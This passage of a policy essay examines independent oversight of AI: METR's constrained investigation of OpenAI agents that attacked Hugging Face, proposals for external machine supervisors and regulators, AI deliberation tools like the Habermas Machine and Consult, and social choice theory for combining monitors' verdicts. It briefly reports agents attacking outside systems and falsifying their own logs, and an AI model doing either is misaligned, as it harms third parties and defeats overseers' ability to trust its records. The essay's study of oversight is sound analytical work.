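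Sawaf extends the criticism to regulators. Under the AI Act, they oversee a system mainly through what its provider reports, so they also depend on the provider's cooperation. That dependence matters little when a chatbot gives a user bad advice. It matters more when someone deliberately misuses a model, and most when an agent acts without anyone's approval and the provider may not know what its system is doing.

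The usual reply is that serious oversight has to be internal because only the company's staff can see the model at work. Sawaf agrees that overseers need this access but argues that they don't have to be insiders, since bank supervisors and drug regulators look inside the companies they govern. The proposed solution is a separate judgment layer between the AI system and its users, in effect a machine supervisor that the developer does not control. Every input and output would pass through it before taking effect, governments would write its rules, and outsiders could inspect its decisions.

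The argument from the meaning of "governance" does not fully support Sawaf's conclusion. Internal checks can prevent harm whether or not they count as governance, though they give outsiders little reason to trust the result. The oversight in the precedents is also less independent than it looks. Companies pay their own financial auditors, and drug makers usually run the trials whose data the regulator examines. To the extent that those arrangements work, they do so because the law requires disclosure and punishes lying.

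Sawaf's layer would need the same legal force, because otherwise it would work only if developers agreed to route their traffic through it. It would monitor only the system's inputs and outputs, although Sawaf says serious oversight has to reach the reasoning inside. A layer placed between a system and its users might not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were running in an internal test. Sawaf leaves the technical design to a later paper.

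### The terms of METR's access to OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation shows what outsiders can get by agreement. On 28 July 2026, the day before it settled its terms with OpenAI, METR published its view of what such an investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises that view.

| What METR said investigators need | What it got |
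|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, which OpenAI selected and supplied |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI set the dates of the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions, including one it had requested, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. It could redact non-public information from the published report, except for the general scope and terms. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and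 OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one.

Critics say that an investigation on these terms can't be called independent, since OpenAI could cut the text and could decline to invite METR next time. METR took no payment apart from the free computing credits, and it says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It also credits OpenAI with inviting the team back twice and supplying much more data, and calls the exercise an excellent precedent. But METR did not want to discourage companies from calling in outsiders, and it acknowledges that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction.

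The agreed scope seems a bigger limitation than the redactions. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned remedies. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine why OpenAI's supervision took so long or who should answer for the delay.

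### Licensed bodies and public authorities

Someone other than the developer could run the supervisor, or at least check it. Each arrangement has a different weakness.

| Who runs it | Incentives | Access to evidence | Main weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Wants to avoid scandals and lawsuits, but loses money when it delays a product | Complete | Can weaken or overrule the supervisor, and outsiders can't verify its work |
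| A licensed private body | Needs clients, and needs to keep its licence | Whatever the licence rules secure | May go easy on the companies that pay it |
| A public authority | Answers to elected politicians and sells nothing | Whatever the law compels | May lack staff and computing power, or come under political pressure |

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the idea of licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under this model, a government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. It then requires AI companies to buy regulatory services from one of them. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checks their results and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

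For machine supervisors, the required outcome could be a maximum miss rate, which the government could check with planted failures without understanding how each monitor works. Rare catastrophes are harder to regulate this way, because there are too few to count and nobody knows whether planted cases resemble them. The market would also be small, so a regulator with four large developers as clients might lose a quarter of its income by being strict with one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks whose securities they rated paid their fees.

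A public authority doesn't have to please clients, but without its own computing budget, it will depend, as METR did, on credits from the company it is investigating. In the United States, the most likely candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which OpenAI has proposed strengthening. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's plan lists obligations that have to be met in sequence, but leaves out the early steps.

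In *AI doesn't need a regulator, it needs a referee*, Congressman Sam Liccardo proposes that CAISI identify the best safety practices for each category of risk. Models that meet them would be protected from liability under state law for that category. This would reward developers for improving their safeguards, but could make it harder to hold anyone responsible when those safeguards fail. If an approved monitor let a harmful action through, the victim might be unable to sue the developer under state law and would have little prospect of suing CAISI.

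### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes to solve the access problem by putting outsiders inside the companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators embedded in the companies;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors;
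- control over the general pace of development.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the plan includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one. The plan would also let the government block training or releases.

The embedded evaluators would have access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to such evaluators in September and has begun working with some. They could follow a problem from one dataset to another without first negotiating a list of questions, an advantage over METR's terms. But they would work every day among people whose cooperation they need, so the pressure METR described could become permanent. Much would depend on who appoints them, whether they can publish without the company's consent, and whether they can go directly to the government. Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework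 from June 2026, developers would engage their own independent evaluators, much as companies hire their own auditors.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many small companies that customise models cannot. They contrast this with safety advocates' long-standing concern that small, downloadable models carry risks of their own.

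The charge partly depends on where the law sets its thresholds. Anthropic's June framework would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, according to Quartz (2026). If the November law kept those limits, it would exempt most of the companies that Sacks wants to protect. Startups dispute that such exemptions spare them the burden, as Lawfare notes. Another drawback is that nobody would have to supervise a dangerous model from a small company.

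In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf distrusts Amodei for a different reason. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Sacks is similarly suspicious of Anthropic but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reports his view that safety is the developers' job, which would leave supervision to the party with the most evidence and the strongest reason to overlook it.

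Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to examine its plan closely, but a rule can help a leading company and still protect the public. It is more useful to ask whether a rule could hurt Anthropic, and a government power to block releases clearly could. The voluntary measures so far are weaker. The accord that the large laboratories signed at the White House on 29 September relies on them to police themselves, and by early December Congress had passed no law to replace it. Anthropic can therefore still remove its embedded evaluators, and no federal law requires its competitors to accept any.

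## Machines as advisers to governments and the public

In spring 2026, the British government asked the public whether it should restrict children's use of social media, games and AI chatbots, and received more than 116,000 responses. Officials used an AI tool to sort the written answers into themes, according to the *Summary of evidence document* (2026) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The tool belongs to the third stage, in which machines advise on the rules themselves instead of supervising an agent.

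Wrong advice may go unnoticed because the people who receive it can't see what it omits, whereas a wrong payment shows up in someone's bank account.

### Four kinds of advice

In *Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy*, the security technologist Schneier (2023) lists separate roles for AI, including making sense of public comments, mediating, helping to write laws and voting on a person's behalf. People often confuse these roles, partly because one product can fill several of them. Each role involves choices that nobody asked the machine to make, as the city council from the earlier example would find when it reviewed its income ceiling for housing benefit.

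Suppose the council asks a machine to summarise 5,000 letters from residents. In 400 of them, residents call the income ceiling too low, and in 30 of those they complain that it counts carers' allowances as income. The machine can list the complaint about carers' allowances separately or include it in the larger theme. If it is included in the larger theme, the council may never learn of it, even if every count in the summary is correct.

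A mediator looks for a statement that residents who disagree can all accept, so it has to choose how much content to give up for agreement. Almost anyone would sign "help should go to those who need it most", but that statement would not help the council decide on a number.

The council could also ask the machine for a recommendation. If a higher ceiling would bring in 300 more households and cost €600,000 a year, the machine can't recommend for or against it without judging whether helping a household is worth €2,000 a year. The machine also chooses which options to compare, and if it compares five possible ceilings, it rules out having no ceiling.

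A delegate in this sense is a machine that speaks or votes for one resident in a collective decision, unlike Tallinn and Ngo's delegates, which carry out tasks. It has to work out the resident's views on subjects they have never mentioned. Schneier expects such delegates to greatly increase participation but leave people less engaged in understanding politics.

A council can ask a machine for a summary and get a recommendation. A summary that ends with "the ceiling should therefore rise" recommends a policy, although nobody asked the machine to weigh the policy's disadvantages.

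### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known machine mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers mostly at Google DeepMind built and which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested on thousands of people. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The machine works like a mediator who sees each party privately, so the participants never talk to one another. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

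1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the system shows the group the leading candidates.
5. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
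6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The system then drafts and selects new statements, using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques.
7. The participants rank the new statements, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Each question therefore involves two kinds of election, one in which the participants vote and one that the machine runs internally with predicted votes. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, calls the second kind a simulated election.

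The model that predicts the votes is a personalised version of the reward models that developers use in training. It takes one person's opinion and one candidate statement, and estimates how much that person would agree with the statement. With five people and 32 candidates, it makes 160 estimates, which the system turns into a ranking for each person. When the researchers removed parts of the system in turn, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements.

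One model drafts all the candidate statements, so many of them will be nearly the same. In an ordinary vote, five versions of a popular statement could split its support and lose to a less popular one. Tessler and colleagues therefore chose the Schulze method, under which near-copies do not split the vote. It compares the statements in pairs and picks the one that beats all the others, if there is one.

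Sometimes no statement beats every other in head-to-head comparisons. Suppose the machine predicts that three of seven residents would rank three statements A, B, C, two would rank them B, C, A, and two would rank them C, A, B. A beats B by five votes to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three. With three statements, the Schulze method in effect ignores the narrowest defeat, here A's loss to C, so A wins. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings meets every reasonable requirement, so the designers' choice of rule also influences the result.

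The simulated election can treat people unequally even when each person has one vote. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. The real vote in step 5 only partly corrects this, because a statement they would have liked may not have reached the group.

### What the experiments found

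The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK, most of them volunteers from an online research platform. Only the 200 people who took part in a virtual citizens' assembly were a representative sample, though *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all the participants as one.

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one randomly chosen member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training, and they earned a bonus for each statement that their group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

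Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of trained amateurs. They saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The machine's advantage was therefore modest, and Tessler and colleagues did not compare it with professional mediators. Its larger advantage was speed, since it took seconds and people took several minutes.

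Critiques improved the statements. In three samples totaling 1,692 participants, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred the revision only because they had worked on it, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then compare revisions that used them with statements that did not. These participants ranked the revisions that used their critiques higher.

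The effect on agreement was real but small. Tessler and colleagues scored each group's agreement as the percentage on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side, so a three-to-two split scored 20 points and a unanimous group 100. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average gain equals about one such change in every five groups. In the first sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

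When group members only read one another's opinions, their views did not converge, so the mediation seems to have brought people closer together. It may not matter much that the mediator was a machine, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

The statements represented minority views fairly well. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the critiques. Participants' own views still moved more often towards the majority than towards the minority. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

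The citizens' assembly met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that a slant in the machine's statements caused the shifts. However, the assembly left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear. The Habermas Machine also does not check facts, so a group that starts with a shared false belief could end up with a well-written statement of it.

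### Criticism since 2024

No independent team appears to have repeated these experiments with people. Critics have concentrated on the machine's goal, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two of their arguments. Volpe argues that Habermas did not want deliberation to aim at consensus, so a system that maximises endorsement may conflict with the theory that inspired it. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the target and the voting rule all reflect a view of what deliberation is for.

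A related complaint is that the participants never meet. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation removes body language and the chance to build relationships.

They also answer part of the objection to consensus. A group statement can describe a disagreement, and people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. But the machine selects statements by predicted agreement, so the group will see a blunt account of a conflict only if the machine predicts that members will like it better than a smoother one.

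AI facilitation may also discourage people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it. If those who distrust AI decline to join, the machine will find common ground only among the rest.

### Habermolt and AI delegates

The Habermas Machine still needs people to read, write and vote. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where an AI agent does most of that work for its user. Bakker, a lead developer of the Habermas Machine, is a co-author. The agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and deliberates on the user's behalf. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion, ranks the candidate statements and may add one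 of its own. The site then uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement.

The platform had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions when Low and colleagues analysed it. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone had an average similarity of 0.745, on a measure that gives 1 when it detects no difference between two texts. The average fell to 0.649 when users gave an interview on the topic beforehand, but longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is ...".

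Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a topic replaces what the agent knows about its user. The evidence is suggestive, but only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who gave them had chosen to take part. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found a similar problem when groups of models stood in for groups of people. A council that consulted its residents' agents might therefore see much more agreement than exists among the residents.

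Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action that most risks misrepresenting them. But only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. A correction changes only the agent's later actions, so similar opinions it has already submitted elsewhere remain.

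The winning statements tended to be vague. Two language models judged how easily a policymaker could act on them, on a scale from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). Statements from Habermolt's method averaged 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other. When the researchers asked a model to read the same opinions and write specific statements, those scored 3.9 and 2.9.

Low and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off between making statements specific and making them recognisable to agents as their own, but the evidence is mixed. The judges also took each agent's point of view and compared each statement with a plain summary. One judge preferred the specific statements in only 26% of clear verdicts, but the other did so in 87%, close to its 93% for Habermolt's method. The study covered ten deliberations and used no human judges, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

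### Advice in actual use

Governments and platforms mostly use AI for more modest jobs than these, and the arrangements for checking it vary widely.

| Use | Who set the question | Who could contest the output | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, UK government | The department running the consultation | Officials can change any label, while respondents can only complain to the department | Its developers, with civil servants as reviewers |
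| Asylum summaries, UK Home Office | The Home Office | Not the claimant, who never sees the summary | The Home Office, on 203 summaries |
| AI-written Community Notes, X | Users who asked for a note on a post | Human raters, before publication | The same raters |
| Diella, Albania | The government | Unclear when the government announced it | No published test at that point |

#### Consult

Consult is the tool that sorted the answers about children's lives online. The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Consult reads the answers in batches, lists the topics in each batch, merges these into a shorter list and rewords it neutrally. Officials can edit the list before Consult assigns each answer to one or more themes. DSIT's *Consult*, the official record of the tool from May 2025, lists GPT-4o as the underlying model.

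*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) studied the first live use of Consult, in a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures with about 2,000 responses. The evaluators worked for the government unit that built Consult. Six policy experts checked every answer and left Consult's themes unchanged for 60%. The average F1 score, which penalises missing and extra themes, was 0.76 out of 1. For example, if Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer and the reviewer wants A, B and C, the score is 0.8.

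Two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other in an earlier test, so 0.76 looks respectable, but automation bias may have raised it. The Scottish reviewers saw Consult's labels before they decided, and took a median of 23 seconds per answer. A test in the official record that compared Consult with two policy advisers was less favourable. Consult matched a senior colleague's choice of themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers.

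Makinson and colleagues argue that the order of the themes matters more to policymakers than exact counts, and report that the corrections barely changed it. In their example question, however, the corrections swapped the two most common themes, which would have changed the answer given to a minister who asked for the public's main concern. Theme A fell from 318 answers to 250, and theme B rose from 277 to 329.

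Consult performed worst on answers that fit none of the themes on its list. It labelled answers "other" 47 times, while the reviewers did so 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added that label, they removed "no reason given". Some reviewers used "other" for general hostility or by mistake, but in other cases they had found a theme that was not on the list. The statistics could therefore include unusual arguments under "no reason given".

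A later consultation, for a review of the water industry, drew more than 50,000 responses. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. At about 1.6 seconds per response, the experts can't have read them all, although the team did review responses from stakeholder organisations by hand.

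According to the same announcement, Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison gives Consult an advantage, because it could match either group. The F1 scores are a fairer test, and Consult also does better on these, scoring 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, compared with 0.74 between the groups themselves. The government says the tool sped up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but gives no evidence that it changed what was decided.

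In the consultation on children, Consult built its initial themes from roughly the first 12,000 responses. Officials then looked for arguments that emerged later, and read all 279 individual emails themselves. The first announcement came 20 days after the consultation closed. DSIT (2026) reported that nine in ten parents backed a social media ban for under-16s. A multiple-choice question is enough to produce a finding like that, so Consult mainly influenced which reasons officials saw.

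Those reasons can be easy to misread. One theme in the answers about the benefits of being online was that parents or teachers should supervise children. According to the government's table, most people in this group saw no benefit in children being on social media, though their answers could be mistaken for conditional support. Even a perfect summary would cover only the people who chose to respond. The department warns that families from lower socio-economic backgrounds were underrepresented, and it commissioned a representative survey alongside the consultation.

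Respondents cannot appeal against how Consult classifies their responses because, according to the official record, the tool makes no decisions. The record also includes legal concerns about whether officials will still properly read and consider every response. In *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, DSIT announced that major consultations would soon go ahead without officials reviewing each response individually, though they would always review the themes. The practical case for this is strong when tens of thousands of people respond, but someone who spent an evening explaining why a forum mattered to their disabled child may reasonably expect a person to read what they wrote.

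#### Asylum summaries, Community Notes and Diella

A machine summary can do more direct harm when it concerns one person. Since April 2026, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has used a language model to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the ministry checked (22%) failed. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between 17% and 28%. The ministry has not published its marking form, so outsiders can't tell whether a typical failure was a wrong date or a missing account of torture.

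Asylum seekers may correct the transcript of their interview, but they can't see the summary that the official reads, so they don't know if it omits a threat. Consult's errors partly cancel out across thousands of answers, and officials can reopen any answer. An asylum seeker has only one case, so errors in other people's summaries can't offset an omission in theirs.

X gives people a much stronger check. In July 2025, it began to let outside developers' AI systems write Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts. The systems could propose notes but not rate them. X published a note only if enough human raters found it helpful, including people who had tended to disagree with one another in the past. The raters can stop a bad note, but a note that people with different views find helpful can still be false. AI can also write notes much faster than raters can read them.

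Albania gave its system the highest title, that of a government minister. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's website, as minister for public procurement and promised that its role would free public tenders from corruption. A person was still legally responsible for the virtual minister, because the presidential decree put Rama in charge of setting it up and running it. The government did not explain at the time what human oversight Diella would have. Choosing between bids also involves recommendations, since someone has to decide how much a lower price should count against a better safety record.

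### Bakker's proposal for automated oversight

All these systems carry information from the public to an institution. Bakker argues that democracies also need machines to check what the institution then does. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Closing the Democratic Loop* (2026), which announced a seminar Bakker gave in June, outlines his argument. Tools such as the Habermas Machine help citizens turn shared views into policies or commitments, but there is no comparable way to check at scale whether institutions keep them.

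Bakker starts with the leading AI companies, which are likely to be the first to automate much of their own work. Outsiders can hold a company to account today partly because its important decisions involve people. Employees can object, leak documents or testify in court, and their emails leave a record. When AI agents do the work, the evidence is in their logs, which no person has time to read.

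The proposed system would read those logs, check whether the company had kept specific commitments and issue signed verdicts. It would refer serious violations to people inside the company, to regulators or to the public, while protecting private and security-sensitive information. Bakker also wants to apply the design to governments and other companies. In the benefits office, the council might promise that a person will phone each family before its payments are stopped. A machine could check every stopped payment for a record of that call, and the public would learn the result without seeing any family's file.

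The best argument for such checks in government, made in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), is that the alternative is often no review at all. Running another copy of an AI system costs little, so oversight could reach decisions that nobody would otherwise examine. The paper also points out that official procedures, besides catching errors, let people take part and force officials to think before they act, and a machine that reads the logs afterwards does neither.

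The proposal also has the same weaknesses as other machine auditors. If violations are rare, people will have to filter out many false alarms before anyone publicly accuses a company. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own records, so the logs need protection from the agents that write them. A signature can show who issued a verdict and that nobody has altered it since, but the verdict may still be wrong. Whoever chooses the auditing model and sets its threshold would have considerable power.

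Bakker's system also needs commitments precise enough to test. The safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires from large AI developers could provide some, where their wording is specific. Machine mediation may provide fewer. Habermolt's winning statements scored around 2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them, which on that scale means a direction without specifics. An auditor could test a promise to phone every family before stopping its payments, but not a consensus that the council should treat claimants with dignity. Someone would first have to turn that consensus into specific commitments, and the residents who reached it might not agree on what those should be.

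## Combining many people's views into one standard or recommendation

When residents or supervisors disagree, each of the three stages of oversight needs a rule for combining their views into one result. Social choice theory studies such rules. In the benefits office, a clerk decides whether an estimated income is accurate enough to base a payment on, and claimants, taxpayers and councillors might each set a different standard. Three monitors may return different verdicts on the same payment. The council's adviser has to use 5,000 letters to recommend one income ceiling.

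Rahwan (2017) explains in *Society-in-the-Loop* why putting a person in charge of a machine does not settle whose standard the machine should follow. A human in the loop can correct the machine's mistakes and answer for the harm it does. That is enough when everyone wants the same thing, as when a pilot watches an autopilot to make sure the plane lands safely. But software that steers millions of cars may protect passengers by putting pedestrians at greater risk, and no single operator has the authority to make that choice.

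Rahwan's "society in the loop" adds a social contract to human supervision. Society has to agree on how to trade values against each other and on who gains and who loses, then check that the machine's behavior matches the agreement. Regulators already make such trade-offs when they set speed limits, since a limit of zero would prevent every accident but nobody wants it. The trade-offs inside a learning system are harder to find, and they can shift as the system learns. To find out what people expect of self-driving cars, Rahwan and colleagues ran a public survey that collected over 30 million decisions about moral dilemmas, but someone still has to choose a rule for combining those decisions.

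### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved exactly which properties such a rule cannot combine. Suppose that two or more people each rank at least three options, and that a rule turns their rankings into one ranking for the group. Arrow's theorem concerns four conditions:

- **Any rankings allowed.** Whatever rankings people submit, the rule produces a complete and consistent group ranking. Consistent means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
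- **Unanimity.** If everyone ranks A above B, the group does too.
- **Independence.** The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two, and not on where anyone places C.
- **No dictator.** There is no one person whose preferences the group ranking follows whatever everyone else wants.

No rule for a finite number of people meets all four. Most voting rules in actual use give up independence.

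The theorem applies only when there are at least three options, because simple majority voting meets every condition when there are two. It also assumes that people may hold any ranking, which isn't true on some questions. For example, suppose each resident has a favourite income ceiling and likes other ceilings less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of such residents, majority votes between pairs of ceilings always produce a consistent ranking.

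The rules covered by Arrow's theorem also use only rankings. The theorem does not apply to a rule that measures how much each household would gain on a scale that allows comparison between households, although people may well dispute the scale. Schneier, in *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, describes ballots as a bottleneck that reduces a voter's detailed views to a few options, and imagines AI systems that convey those views in full. That could supply information that rankings leave out, but two residents who want different ceilings would still disagree after explaining their reasons at length.

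### How the order of votes can decide the winner

Suppose the council has €600,000 to spend and three policies to choose from. It could raise the income ceiling (A), pay existing claimants more (B) or hire advisers who help people find cheaper housing (C). Three groups of equal size rank them as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families just above the ceiling | A | B | C |
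| Existing claimants | B | C | A |
| People looking for a flat | C | A | B |

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences go round in a circle. If the council holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining policy in the second, the result depends entirely on the order:

| First vote | Second vote | Policy adopted |
|---|---|---|
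| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |
| A beats B | C beats A | C |

The policy that enters the voting last always wins. An adviser that suggests the order of the votes therefore chooses the policy, even though the residents cast every vote and the adviser reports their preferences accurately. This can happen without anyone intending it. If the adviser happened to put its most detailed proposal last on every agenda, detailed proposals would tend to win.

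The order in which policies are compared doesn't matter when one policy beats each of the others, since it will win whenever it comes up. The choice of policies to put on the list always matters. Low and colleagues sorted ten ways of combining the views of Habermolt's AI delegates by who writes the candidate statements and who chooses among them. In one method, a single call to a language model produces 15 deliberately varied statements, which all the agents then rank. Every agent has an equal say in the ranking, but only statements the model wrote can win. A rule that compares all the pairs at once, like the one in the Habermas Machine, removes an adviser's power over the order but not over the list. Letting residents add their own options would reduce the adviser's power over the list.

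### When people gain by misreporting their views

Voters can counter an agenda by voting strategically. In the first row of the table above, existing claimants end up with A, the policy they like least. If they vote for C in the first round, even though they prefer B, C goes through and beats A, and they get their second choice.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that nearly every voting rule sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting their preferences. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance, where people may submit any ranking and at least three options can win. Under any such rule, either there is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins, or a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

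The theorem does not show that people will lie, or that lying usually helps them. To gain by lying, a claimant has to know roughly how the others will vote, and one who guesses wrong may end up worse off. An AI delegate that votes on its user's behalf might spot these opportunities better than the user can. Even if all three groups looked ahead, the three agendas in the table would produce C, A and B respectively, so an adviser that expected this could still get the policy it wanted.

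Some rules fall outside the theorem. Drawing one ballot at random gives nobody a reason to lie, but it sometimes selects a policy that almost everyone dislikes. For a number such as the income ceiling, the median works better. Suppose five residents want ceilings of €20,000, €24,000, €25,000, €30,000 and €40,000. The average is €27,800, and the last resident can raise it to €39,800 by claiming to want €100,000. The median is €25,000 whether that resident exaggerates or not. With the median, nobody has a reason to lie as long as each resident prefers ceilings closer to their favourite.

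### When supervisors agree on the parts and not on the whole

Combining the verdicts of machine supervisors can go wrong without any strategy. Suppose a company tells three monitors to block an action only if it is both outside the user's instructions and harmful:

| | Outside instructions? | Harmful? | Block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Monitor 3 | No | Yes | No |
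| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

A majority of monitors can contradict itself even when each monitor is consistent. Suppose monitors must block an action if it is both outside the instructions and harmful, and otherwise let it through. Most may consider the action outside the instructions and most may consider it harmful, yet most would let it through. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. When questions are linked in this way, no rule that counts all monitors equally and decides every question by the same method can turn every combination of consistent individual verdicts into complete and consistent group verdicts.

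The company can escape by treating the questions differently. It could take votes on the two parts and work out the answer from them, or it could take a single vote on whether to block. Suppose each monitor judges each part correctly 80% of the time and all their errors are independent:

| What the action is really like | Blocked, voting on the parts | Blocked, voting on the whole |
|---|---|---|
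| Outside instructions and harmful | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Outside instructions but harmless | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Neither | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Voting on the parts catches more of the bad actions but also stops more of the harmless ones. If bad actions are rare, the harm from the extra false alarms could outweigh the benefit of the extra detections. Real monitors share blind spots, so the exact figures would differ. Voting on the whole also has a drawback not shown in the table. After an accident, the company might find in its log that most of its monitors had judged the action unauthorised and most had judged it harmful, but the action still went ahead.

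The company can at least settle the matter by testing both methods on cases where it knows whether an agent exceeded its instructions. That question usually has a right answer, as Condorcet's jury theorem requires. The same test can't be run on how high the income ceiling should be, because nobody has correct answers to check the results against.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Developers combine people's views whenever they train a reward model on comparisons from many raters, usually without choosing a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard method still applies one, the Borda count, which here ranks each answer by the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

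Training adjusts each answer's score until the answer's predicted win rate, averaged over all the alternatives, matches its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank answers by their actual average win rates, as a Borda count does. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who found it long before language models existed. The result holds exactly only with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models have limited data and must generalise to answers nobody rated, so they only approximate a Borda count.

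Suppose raters compare three draft letters from the benefits office. X is blunt, Y is apologetic, and Z is a clumsier version of Y. Sixty percent of the raters rank them X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X.

| Letter | Win rate against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
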